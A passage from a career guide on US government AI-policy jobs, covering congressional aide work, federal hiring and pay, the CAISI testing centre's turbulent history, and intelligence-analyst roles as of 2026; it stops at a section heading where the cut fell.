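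Joe Biden ordered limits on these investments in August 2023 without waiting for Congress, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. Supporters still wanted a law because a later president could cancel the rules. In December 2024 congressional leaders included one in a spending bill, but they dropped that bill after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked it, and the shorter bill that replaced it left the limits out.

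By 2025 Casey had lost his seat and McHenry had retired. Cornyn found a new Democratic partner, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, and the Senate put the proposal in its NDAA again. The final compromise combined rules for whole technologies with the power to impose sanctions, which gave each side in the earlier dispute part of what it wanted. Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025. Negotiators also dropped Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, on chip sales, from the bill.

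Bills don't name the staff who worked on them, so it is hard to tell which aide wrote which clause. Most of the work would have fallen to aides in the sponsors' offices and on the two committees with jurisdiction, Senate Banking and House Financial Services. An aide typically decides what a clause should do and asks the Office of the Legislative Counsel, a team of nonpartisan lawyers, to turn it into legal text. The aide then shows the draft to other offices, finds out what each would need to support it, and advises the member on which changes to accept.

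The law directs the Treasury to ban some investments in AI, advanced chips, quantum technology, supercomputers and hypersonic systems, and to require notice of others. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write new rules, and its 2025 rules apply until it replaces them. The 2025 rules ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Investors don't have to report a deal if the number of operations is below a lower threshold.

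This took four and a half years, much longer than a typical legislative assistant stays in the job, so several aides may have worked on the idea and left before it passed. Those who stayed on Capitol Hill had to be ready to try again with each large bill, since such bills can include provisions on almost any subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, includes a law on water projects and another on forests. The House and Senate still had differences to settle when they released their versions on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

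### What the work rewards

A legislative assistant might cover AI, telecoms, farming and veterans. One afternoon, the office might learn that the House will vote that evening on 30 amendments, including one that would stop the Pentagon from buying AI systems developed in China. The assistant would have perhaps 20 minutes to find out what that amendment would do, who supports it and whether it would hurt any employer in the district. The assistant would then give the member three sentences and a recommendation to vote yes or no.

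A specialist would want to spend a week on whether a system still counts as Chinese after an American company has modified it. The question is worth asking, and an aide who spots it can call an expert before the vote. But the member has to vote either way, so even an excellent memo won't help if it arrives the next morning.

Political judgement is harder to learn from outside Congress. An aide needs to know which committee chair will see an amendment as an intrusion and which colleague would rather have a small win now than a better bill next year. An aide may also have to help the member vote against a policy the aide favours. People who resent doing this are likely to be unhappy and may become less useful to the member.

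Discretion matters because members depend on private advice. Aides generally don't publish their own opinions on bills, and the member gets the credit for their work. This may frustrate a researcher used to publishing under their own name. Investigators' work is less private. A former chief oversight counsel told Macagnone that people scrutinise "every footnote, every comma" of it. Trump has described the Democrats' planned investigations as extortion.

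Emmy Ly, a security engineer who interned at TechCongress, advises engineers to choose a narrow policy area and commit to it. This is sensible for someone who wants a fellowship or a think tank job. A junior legislative assistant may still want a speciality, but the office decides which other issues they cover. Ly's other advice, to write often and get to know people with different politics, applies just as well in Congress.

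### How it goes wrong

People who care about AI are probably most often disappointed by how little time they get for it. An aide who divided a 60-hour week evenly among ten subjects would have six hours for AI, and a farm bill or a veterans' hospital scandal could take those too. Before accepting a job, applicants should ask for the full list of issues they would cover and how much the member did on AI in the past year. A committee job solves much of this problem but usually takes several years to get.

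Low pay is hardest on people without savings or family help. The median staff assistant earns about $5,100 a month before tax in an expensive city, and someone at the legal minimum earns $3,750. Promotion to legislative assistant adds about $18,000 a year at the median, so waiting three years for it instead of one makes a considerable difference to earnings. The data can't show how many people turn these jobs down because they can't afford to take them.

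Aides who do their jobs well can still lose them when their boss loses an election. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, lost in November 2026, so her personal staff need new jobs and her committee staff will have a new boss if they keep their jobs. Cornyn lost his party's nomination the same year, so neither of the senators who first proposed the investment limits will be in office when the Treasury's new rules are due. Working for a member with a safe seat reduces this risk, though members also retire. Aides with friends in several offices usually hear of openings sooner.

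Turnover also harms Congress. An older survey, the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, found that staff averaged 3.1 years on Capitol Hill and that 65% planned to leave within five years. Long-serving aides knew more about procedure and policy, so an AI specialist who stays for six or seven years may become unusually valuable.

Members introduce some bills mainly for publicity. A member introduces one after a frightening news story, issues a press release and never asks the committee to consider it, though an aide may have spent a month on the text. Democrats will introduce many AI bills in 2027 that Trump would veto, and some of their sponsors will know this when they introduce them.

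Such a bill can still be useful if it gives negotiators workable text later, as the investment proposal did after its early failures. Bills with a better chance of passing usually have either a sponsor from each party and a committee chair who has agreed to consider them, or a plausible place in a bill that must pass. In an interview, an applicant can ask which of the member's proposals became law, including any that passed as part of someone else's bill.

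## Getting a post in a federal agency or the White House

Executive branch staff carry out the laws that congressional aides write, by issuing export licences, running tests and preparing budgets. Executive branch jobs generally pay better than those in Congress and take longer to get. The administration has changed the rules for hiring and firing these staff several times since January 2025, so older career guides are often out of date.

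### The ways in

Most federal civilian employees work in the competitive service and got their jobs by applying through USAJOBS. The competitive service had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

Other jobs are in the "excepted service", which has looser rules. It includes agencies' lawyers, most intelligence officers, and people in Pathways, a programme for student interns and recent graduates. Agencies don't always advertise these jobs on USAJOBS, so a law student interested in export controls should check agencies' own websites too. Agencies can often hire interns permanently without a new competition.

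The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can also let agencies hire directly for jobs where candidates are scarce or the need is urgent, as it has for some technical occupations. An agency hiring this way must still advertise the job, but it doesn't have to rank applicants or apply veterans' preference, the hiring advantage that many veterans have by law. A similar authority covers recent college graduates. OPM (2026) confirmed in February that an agency's hires under it are capped at 15% of its comparable competitive hires, so few graduates will get in that way.

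Term appointments last more than a year and usually no more than four. They suit someone who wants to try government without leaving industry for good, but they don't guarantee a permanent job.

Researchers from universities, nonprofits and national laboratories can also work in an agency on secondment for two years, and sometimes four, under the same law that many fellowships use. Agencies lend staff to each other too, and many career officials reach the White House this way. A Commerce Department analyst might spend a year on the National Security Council staff, with Commerce still paying the salary, and then go back.

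Political appointees fill about 4,000 posts, of which roughly 1,300 need the Senate's approval. The most junior appointees write speeches, manage schedules or advise one senior official. The White House personnel office relies partly on recommendations from campaigns, members of Congress and friendly think tanks, so applying without one rarely works. Posts can open whenever appointees leave, but the next big round of hiring will come after the presidential election of November 2028.

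### One application, step by step

Suppose the Energy Department needs a GS-13 analyst to work on the electricity supply for AI data centres. GS-13 is a typical grade for an experienced specialist who doesn't manage anyone.

The manager first needs approval from the department's Strategic Hiring Committee, which includes the deputy secretary. Trump ordered agencies to set up these committees in October 2025, and OPM told the committees to use their own judgement rather than routinely accept managers' requests. Executive Gov reported that agencies must justify every position in terms of the administration's priorities. A manager may therefore be unable to hire even a strong candidate.

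Staff then list the job's tasks and the skills needed for them, and advertise it on USAJOBS. The advertisement must state the pay, the duties, the qualifications and how the department will rate applicants. Candidates submit a résumé of no more than two pages. The application may also include three short essay questions about their commitment to the Constitution, how they would make government more efficient, and their work ethic. The judge in Boston blocked only a fourth question, about the president's priorities.

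Human resources staff first check whether each applicant is legally eligible, then whether they are qualified. An applicant for a GS-13 job normally needs a year of relevant work at the GS-12 level. The person checking may know little about AI or electricity, so the résumé has to make it obvious how the applicant's experience meets the job's requirements. For example, "led energy projects" could fail where "wrote three forecasts of data centre demand for a state regulator" would pass.

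The remaining applicants take at least one assessment of their skills, such as a work sample, a written test or a structured interview. Many agencies used to rely on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, often from 1 to 5, which rewarded boasting. In May 2025, OPM banned agencies from using these questionnaires to rank applicants. Only about 20% of positions involved a skills-based assessment in the 2024 fiscal year, and the target for 2027 is 100%, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026).

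Under the "rule of many", the department sets a passing score and sends the manager a list of the people who reached it. Veterans can get extra points. The manager decides how many people to interview and how many times, then makes an offer conditional on background checks. Other agencies may be able to hire from the same list, so an applicant whom the Energy Department turns down could get a call from one of them. Kupor, OPM's director, wants at least 60% of new competitive hires in the 2027 fiscal year to come from shared lists (*Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, 2026).

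The official average for this process was 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year, and OPM's target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. OPM starts counting when the manager confirms the need for the job and stops on the new employee's first day. If the manager confirmed the need on 11 January 2027, the analyst would start on 22 April at the average pace, or on 1 April if the agency met the target. A Top Secret clearance could delay the start date by months.

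The average may not be very accurate. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) states that the government lacks complete, reliable data on hiring. The average also doesn't show the large differences between agencies, so applicants should keep looking for other jobs until they have a final offer.

### What a GS-13 earns in Washington

General Schedule pay consists of a national base rate and an addition for the local labour market. In 2026 the base rate for a GS-13 runs from $90,925 at step 1 to $118,204 at step 10, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*. In the Washington area the addition is 33.94%, so a GS-13 there earns between $121,785 a year at step 1 and $158,322 at step 10, before tax.

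Staff who perform acceptably move up a step every year at first, but later steps take two or three years each. The analyst would earn $133,964 after three years and reach the top of the grade after 18. New employees pay 4.4% of their salary into a pension, or about $5,400 a year at step 1.

| Grade | Usual minimum for a newcomer | Washington pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | Bachelor's degree with strong grades | $57,736–75,059 |
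| GS-9 | Master's degree | $70,623–91,815 |
| GS-11 | Doctorate | $85,447–111,087 |
| GS-12 | A year of work at GS-11 level | $102,415–133,142 |
| GS-13 | A year of work at GS-12 level | $121,785–158,322 |
| GS-14 | A year of work at GS-13 level | $143,913–187,093 |
| GS-15 | A year of work at GS-14 level | $169,279–197,200 |

OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* lists the pay. Newcomers normally start at step 1, but an agency can offer unusually well-qualified people a higher step. The agency has to approve the higher step before the person starts work, so the time to ask is between the offer and the first day. Starting the GS-13 job at step 5 instead of step 1 would add $16,239 a year.

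The 2026 rates may still apply in 2027. Trump plans to freeze civilian pay that year, with exceptions for law enforcement, according to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026). Members of both parties have asked congressional leaders for a rise of at least 3.8% instead (Wagner, *Lawmakers call on leadership to override Trump's planned pay freeze*, 2026). A 3.8% rise would add $4,628 to the annual salary of a GS-13 at step 1.

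### The offices that matter for AI

Three White House offices do much of the work on AI. 80,000 Hours considers jobs in these offices among the hardest in government to get, because they often go to people with long experience or old friends in the administration.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by political appointee Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and drafts strategies. It led work on the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The office is small and has traditionally relied on scientists on loan from agencies and universities, so researchers have a better chance of joining through a government contact than by waiting for an advertised job.

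The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' spending requests and their most important draft regulations. It also tells agencies how they may buy and use AI. Most of its staff are career civil servants, and it hires some budget examiners straight from master's programmes. These examiners can have unusual influence for a first job. For example, one who covers the Commerce Department could recommend more or less money for AI testing.

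The National Security Council staff bring departments together to prepare the president's decisions on subjects such as chip exports. Many are diplomats, military officers and intelligence analysts on loan from other parts of government. In May 2025 the administration removed dozens of people from the staff. Those on loan had an agency to return to, which is a good reason to join from a permanent government job.

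The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, needs engineers, lawyers, economists and investigators. An engineer there might have to work out whether 5,000 chips ordered by a cloud company in Malaysia are really for a laboratory in China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications too, so the engineer also has to convince colleagues with different priorities.

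Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most laboratory scientists are not federal employees, don't apply through USAJOBS and don't get General Schedule pay. Some of these scientists test whether AI models reveal dangerous nuclear information. This work requires secret knowledge that few people outside government have. Officials at the department's headquarters have less technical jobs but more say over what the laboratories work on.

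The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hires mainly scientists and engineers. It can't force companies to do anything, but many use its standards. In 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST also hires consultants by the day, at 2026 rates of $348.56 to $629.84 for the equivalent of grades GS-13 to GS-15. Many AI researchers in industry earn several times as much, so the people who accept tend to do so for reasons other than pay.

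### What happened to the AI testing centre

CAISI is the obvious employer for a technical person who wants to work on AI safety in government. Its history is also a good indication of how stable such a job is.

Joe Biden's administration set up the centre within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute after his October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute had no power to compel anyone, but leading companies agreed to share details of their models. Its staff tested models and wrote guidelines.

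In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name reflected a shift in emphasis away from safety, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

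Its leadership changed even more often in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Chris Fall replaced him that month and resigned in July. Fall had previously directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked at the White House science office and spent three years as a vice president of MITRE, the nonprofit research contractor.

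A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but still hadn't in November.

The centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. If benefits add a third to salaries, that would pay for about 60 GS-13 employees and leave nothing for computing. The centre has also lost staff, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

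It then stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. This matters to prospective staff as well as the public, because evaluators who can't publish have less to show later employers.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised an article in The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's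 leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are useful only if people believe the results. An official who reports to the president's advisers has much less distance from politics than a scientist at NIST.

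Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. It has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, and a warning is more likely to affect a decision if the person giving it works near the people making the decision. A private briefing may achieve more than a respected report that nobody in the White House reads.

Both sides could be right, since the centre could gain access while losing independence. The halt in publication is the best evidence for the critics, but it began before the October plan, and nobody has publicly shown that the White House ordered it. A bigger budget would best support the other side, but so far it has only been talked about. Representative Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, though the president could still choose whom to listen to.

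A model tester who joined in 2024 and stayed until November 2026 would have worked for at least four heads, in an office that had three different names. But the testing job survived every change, and the same skills are in demand at AI companies and at the British institute. The director's job has been much less secure, so someone considering it should have another job to go back to.

### The cuts of 2025

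Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day back in office and extended the freeze until 15 October 2025. Immigration enforcement, national security and public safety were exempt. In February he also ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left.

Nearly 378,000 people left the major agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). This is roughly one new employee for every three who left, and a net loss of about 251,000. Most agencies shrank by more than 10%, and several by more than 30%. Fortune (2026) reported a slightly larger net loss of 264,000 from January 2025 to January 2026, based on 386,826 departures.

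Only about 17,000 of those departures were formal layoffs, and most people resigned or retired. OPM, which expected about 317,000 departures in 2025, attributed more than 90% of them to voluntary programmes and normal turnover. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes government careers, called the departures a "forced exodus", according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. Someone who resigns because their office is about to close counts as a voluntary departure, so the official percentage is a poor measure of how many people wanted to leave.

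Because of the cuts, applicants face more competition from former officials, and juniors who get in have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. They may also get more responsibility.

### Tech Force and the hiring of 2026

By mid-2026 the administration was recruiting again. Kupor was promoting job websites for students, advertisements shared between agencies and special programmes for technologists. Biden's administration had used all three, as Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. In November, Kupor and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went to Texas Christian University to urge students to consider federal careers, but young people's interest was waning, according to Newhouse (2026) in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*.

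For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, Kupor has told agencies that at least 33% of their outside hires should be early in their careers, including interns, recent graduates and other entry-level staff. Agencies must set aside jobs and money for these hires and for specialists in AI and data science. An agency that expects to miss the target has to explain why, and how it will catch up, but the memo mentions no penalty.

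Kupor also wants agencies to put new jobs, especially in technology and customer service, outside the Washington area where they can. This helps software engineers who live elsewhere, but it is less helpful for people who want to influence policy, since most of the officials they would need to persuade are still in Washington.

Tech Force, the best-known of the new programmes, recruits early-career technologists for two-year jobs in agencies, mostly at grades GS-13 and GS-14. OPM screens the applicants centrally and agencies choose from its list. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) gave salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. The top figure is more than a GS-14 can earn in Washington, so it presumably reflects special pay rates or jobs in more expensive cities.

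The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted to hire 1,000 people for Tech Force by the end of March 2026, but it only began offering candidates to agencies around April. By May it had hired about 200 people, 10 of whom had started work, and by June about 60 had started. On 17 November, more than seven months after the deadline, OPM director Scott Kupor said Tech Force had about 500 engineers, half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

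Officials blame some of the delay on the ordinary hiring process. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said it took a long time to get people started even after Tech Force had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme for vetting cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post.

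Democrats in Congress asked Kupor what people would conclude from a two-year job about the stability of a federal career. He replied that young people think in "small increments" rather than 40-year careers, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*. This may be true of engineers who can easily return to industry, but two years is short for someone who needs months to get a clearance and more to learn how an agency works.

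Tech Force members mainly build things, working in software, data, cybersecurity and product management, so most will have little to do with how the government treats AI companies. The work can still lead to a policy job, since an engineer who has tried to get an AI system approved in a federal agency knows which rules cause trouble. Some agencies have their own versions, including NASA Force and the Pentagon's War Force.

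Another option for students is the CyberAI Scholarship for Service, which pays for study that combines AI and cybersecurity. Recipients must then do related work for the government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. Because agency hiring is so unpredictable, students should ask what happens to this obligation if they can't find a qualifying job.

### Weaker job protection for policy staff

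An agency that wants to fire an established civil servant normally has to give notice and reasons, and the employee can appeal to an independent board. New employees don't have most of these rights during probation, which usually lasts a year. Since April 2025, a new employee loses the job at the end of probation unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

The administration has also removed protection against dismissal from some established staff. Schedule Policy/Career, formerly Schedule F, is a category for career employees whose work influences policy. Agencies can dismiss them "at will", without the usual process or appeal. Government Executive reported that Trump moved about 8,000 people into this category in June 2026. OPM had earlier estimated that about 50,000 jobs might eventually qualify.

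Supporters argue that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that it should not be almost impossible to remove officials who obstruct it. Opponents reply that officials who fear for their jobs will stop giving unwelcome advice. An export-control analyst might hesitate to write that a chip sale would help China's military if the secretary had already praised the sale in public.

Agencies are still supposed to hire these employees on merit, and the employees don't automatically leave when the president does. But AI policy jobs are the kind that can end up in the category, while an engineer who runs an agency's servers is probably safer. Civil servants used to accept lower pay partly in return for job security, which a policy analyst can no longer count on.

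### Which skills help

AI expertise helps people get hired, but they rarely need to be leading researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks it is enough to know how AI systems work and where people disagree about them. Knowing how government works is at least as useful. A newcomer who understands computer chips still has to learn which office can change a licensing rule, which lawyer has to approve the change and which department will object.

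Much of the work is getting other people to agree on a text. Suppose a draft rule covers "advanced AI systems". The Pentagon wants an exception for its contractors, the lawyers want a definition that courts will uphold, and OMB wants to know what the rule will cost companies. A good analyst finds wording that all three can accept and that still achieves the rule's purpose. Colleagues will stop sending drafts to an analyst who wins every argument but makes enemies.

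Officials often rely on people they already trust, so contacts matter both before and after a job offer. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington. Once hired, people can become better known by commenting on draft reports and joining working groups. 80,000 Hours also warns that success depends on more than ability, and that long hours and high turnover can lead to burnout. People who dislike networking may do better in research.

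### Is a junior civil service job a good first step?

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It makes exceptions for people with a lot of relevant experience outside government and for civil servants who are already fairly senior. It thinks a junior job at a think tank can be particularly good preparation.

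The events of the past two years support this advice. A junior applicant in 2026 faces hiring committees, a probable pay freeze and weaker protection. They may also spend years on work unrelated to AI, since an agency can assign new staff wherever it is short of people.

But the same guide argues that decision-makers often defer to experts, so even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, and that carrying out policies is often harder than thinking of them. Both points favour working in an agency. Promotion can also be quick at first. Many policy jobs come with a planned path through several grades, so a graduate with a master's degree who starts at GS-9 can reach GS-13 in three years, with pay rising from $70,623 to at least $121,785. A CSET research analyst starts on slightly more but has no such automatic path.

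A GS-13 employee still ranks well below the people who make the decisions. Reaching the top career jobs often takes a decade or more, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects the most important decisions on AI to be made before 2030.

The advice is therefore sound for most junior jobs but not all. A budget examiner at OMB, a licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security or a tester at CAISSI handles relevant decisions from the first year and learns things that outsiders can't. A junior analyst in an office that happens to use AI to process benefit claims gets a steady salary and perhaps a clearance, but could learn more about AI policy at a think tank. An engineer with ten years' experience has little reason to take a junior job in any of these offices, and should apply at GS-13 or above or take a term appointment.

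## Working in an intelligence service

Intelligence agencies also hire civil servants, and some of their new analysts study foreign AI full-time from the first year. Their reports can reach the president. But analysts may not argue for a policy at work, and most can never speak freely about what they did there. The job suits people who mainly want officials to get the facts right, though it can frustrate those who already want a particular law passed.

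### The jobs that involve AI

Analysts assess what foreign governments and companies are doing with AI, such as how good China's best models are and where its labs get their chips. The CIA covers all these subjects, while the Defense Intelligence Agency concentrates on foreign armed forces. A small bureau at the State Department writes for diplomats. The Energy Department's intelligence office wants scientists and engineers as well as specialists in international affairs, according to *Serve With Us*, the intelligence community's guide to its employers. Most new analysts have a bachelor's or master's degree, in anything from computer science to Chinese history.

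Technical staff build the tools that analysts use. The CIA advertises for data scientists, who develop models that find patterns in text, images and maps, and for AI specialists, who choose AI tools and help write the rules for using them. These people influence how the government uses AI much more than how it treats AI companies.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employs mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to find weaknesses in AI systems and help companies protect them from foreign hackers. The center has published guidance on topics such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The center would suit a security engineer who worries that China will steal the most advanced American models.

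The NSA is reorganising. In September 2026 its director, General Joshua Rudd, gave staff 30 days to start replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which had included the AI Security Center. Applicants may therefore want to ask which mission center a job falls under and who runs it.

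The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), funds risky research at universities and companies for the intelligence agencies. Its programme managers usually have a doctorate or an equivalent research record, so the job doesn't suit new graduates. They propose a research problem, decide how to test solutions, choose the teams and leave after three to five years. One programme, TrojAI, looked for ways to detect hidden triggers in AI models, such as a sticker that makes a self-driving car's software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A manager with a few million dollars to spend can get several laboratories working on a neglected safety problem.

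Other officers collect the information. CIA case officers persuade foreigners to reveal secrets, and they train for a year or more before their first posting. FBI agents investigate spying inside the United States. They investigated Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. New FBI agents must be between 23 and 36. Agencies assign collectors according to need, so someone who joins to work on AI could spend years on terrorism or Russia.

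### Applying, and what the jobs pay

Intelligence jobs are in the excepted service, so agencies can run their own recruitment. CIA candidates submit their details through its website, and recruiters contact the ones they want. The NSA and several other agencies share a recruitment site, while ODNI advertises some posts on USAJOBS. Students can apply for paid or unpaid summer internships, and some agencies also take interns during the academic year. The NSA has programmes for high school students too. Interns also need vetting, so it is sensible to apply about a year ahead.

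Public information on pay is incomplete. The CIA's page on AI and data science jobs lists no salaries or entry requirements, so candidates have to ask a recruiter. The General Schedule is a reasonable guide, since ODNI and the CIA use its grades and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies have pay bands that roughly follow them. On that scale, an analyst in Washington who starts at GS-9 with a master's degree earns at least $70,623 in 2026, and an IARPA manager at GS-15 earns at least $169,279. Some agencies pay more for scarce technical skills, but joining will almost always mean a pay cut for a good machine learning engineer.

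### From a question to a decision

An official rewriting chip export rules might want to know whether a Chinese company could have trained its latest model without smuggled Nvidia chips. The official sends the question to the intelligence agencies, often through the National Security Council staff. The agencies decide how much effort to spend on it based on a ranked list of priorities that the president approves. Foreign AI is now one of those priorities, so the question should get attention.

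A CIA analyst then gathers what the agencies already have, which might include intercepted messages, a report from a human source, the company's research papers and satellite images of a data centre. If none of this shows how many chips the company bought, the analyst can ask collectors to find out. The draft puts the conclusion first, then explains how reliable the sources are and what is still unknown.

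Analysts have to be exact about probability. In 1951 an American intelligence report warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Under current standards "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts also state their confidence, which is a judgement about the quality of the evidence. They could conclude with low confidence that a company very likely used smuggled chips, if all their evidence pointed that way but came from one untested source.

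Analysts from other agencies then comment on the draft, a step called coordination. Someone at the Energy Department may point out that the data centre doesn't draw enough electricity for the number of chips in the report. The author can change the text, find better evidence or let the other agency record its disagreement. Coordination can take hours for a short item and months for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of joint assessment, which the heads of the agencies approve.

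Coordination doesn't always produce the right answer. The 2002 estimate on Iraq concluded that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme, partly because Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The government's best experts on uranium-enrichment centrifuges, who worked at the Energy Department, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The estimate recorded their view only as a dissent. After the invasion, inspectors found that the tubes had been for rockets. AI experts could easily end up in the same position, so they need to be able to explain technical objections to people without their training.

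The resulting report for decision-makers is called finished intelligence, to distinguish it from the raw information behind it. The most important items go into the President's Daily Brief. Other officials get their own briefings, where they can ask about a source or give the analyst a new question to answer. The official who asked about the chips might then tighten the rule, leave it alone or decide that relations with China matter more for now, and the analyst may never find out why.

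### Why analysts don't recommend policy

Analysts inform policy but do not recommend it. The intelligence community's standards require them to be objective and forbid them to shape an assessment to support a particular policy or political view. These rules exist because officials would stop trusting intelligence if they suspected analysts were using it to win an argument.

An analyst can write that stricter export controls would probably delay a Chinese laboratory by six to 12 months, and that smugglers in two named countries would then try to fill the gap. The analyst can also compare the likely effects of several options if an official asks, but must not write that the president should choose the strictest one.

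Sherman Kent argued in 1949 that analysts had to be close enough to policymakers to know what they needed, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. Robert Gates, who led the CIA from 1991 to 1993, put more weight on closeness because he thought analysts who kept their distance wrote reports that nobody used. Analysts still hold both views, and the right distance probably depends on the policymaker.

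The rule has drawbacks for someone who joins in order to change policy. An analyst who favours strict export controls may discover that they are failing. The analyst must report this as plainly as good news, knowing that opponents of the controls will quote the report. Officials can also choose not to ask for analysis. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later wrote that the administration went to war without requesting any strategic assessment of the country. Congress, not the White House, had asked for the 2002 estimate.

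Analysts have some influence over which facts reach officials. They can propose subjects for reports and warn about things officials haven't asked about. If the cabinet is split on whether China is one year behind in AI or three, an intelligence estimate its members trust may do more to settle the argument than a think tank paper. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because both the report and the discussion are usually secret.

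Intelligence work suits people who are unsure which policies are right and expect the answer to depend on what other countries are doing. People who want to argue for particular rules should probably work in Congress or at a think tank instead.

### One post to aim for

National intelligence officers are the intelligence community's senior specialists on a region or subject. They sit on the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that leads joint assessments. In March 2026 ODNI advertised for a deputy to the officer who covers new technologies, including AI. The job involves overseeing estimates, briefing members of Congress and military leaders, and building relationships with experts in universities and business, according to ODNI's *Deputy National Intelligence Officer for Emerging & Disruptive Technologies* (2026).

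The job paid $121,785 to $187,093, covering grades GS-13 and GS-14. The vacancy was open for just 15 days, and only to current permanent federal employees. Applicants from outside ODNI needed written support from their own agency and would come on loan. The successful candidate would gain influence but keep their existing grade and salary.

| What the advertisement required | Where someone could learn or show it |
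|---|---|
| Finished intelligence on the subject, produced as lead analyst or as a manager of analysts | Several years at an agency such as the CIA or the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Extensive knowledge of new technologies, such as AI, and of technology acquisition | A technical degree or job, followed by work on foreign AI or chip supply chains |
| Enough knowledge of collection to spot gaps in what the agencies know | Writing requests to collectors and following up on the results |
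| Ability to represent the whole intelligence community when agencies disagree | Coordinating contentious drafts, or a temporary posting to another agency |
| Use of analytical methods such as modelling and link analysis | Data science courses, or projects with technical staff |
| Readiness to change one's mind when new information arrives | Past assessments that the candidate revised, and why |
| Bachelor's degree | University |

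ODNI also preferred candidates with experience editing other people's analysis and dealing with the National Security Council staff or the White House science office. Candidates needed to have, or be able to get, a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a polygraph. They had to answer four essay questions in up to 200 words each, without using AI. A judge blocked one of these questions, about advancing the president's executive orders, six months later.

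The list is most useful for deciding what to do first. It didn't include a doctorate, publications or experience at an AI company. The hard part for an outsider is having written finished intelligence, which only people inside the system can do. A graduate who joined as a GS-9 analyst in 2027 might reach GS-13 around 2030 and be a serious candidate for a post like this a year or two later.

ODNI has opened some jobs to outsiders. According to an older advertisement, a post in its office for economic security and emerging technologies was open to any US citizen living in the country. The post required only one to three years' experience in a field such as AI, microelectronics or export controls, but also thorough knowledge of how the intelligence agencies work, which would favour former contractors and military officers. New permanent staff had a two-year trial period, twice as long as in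 most departments.

### What Clayton's task force changes

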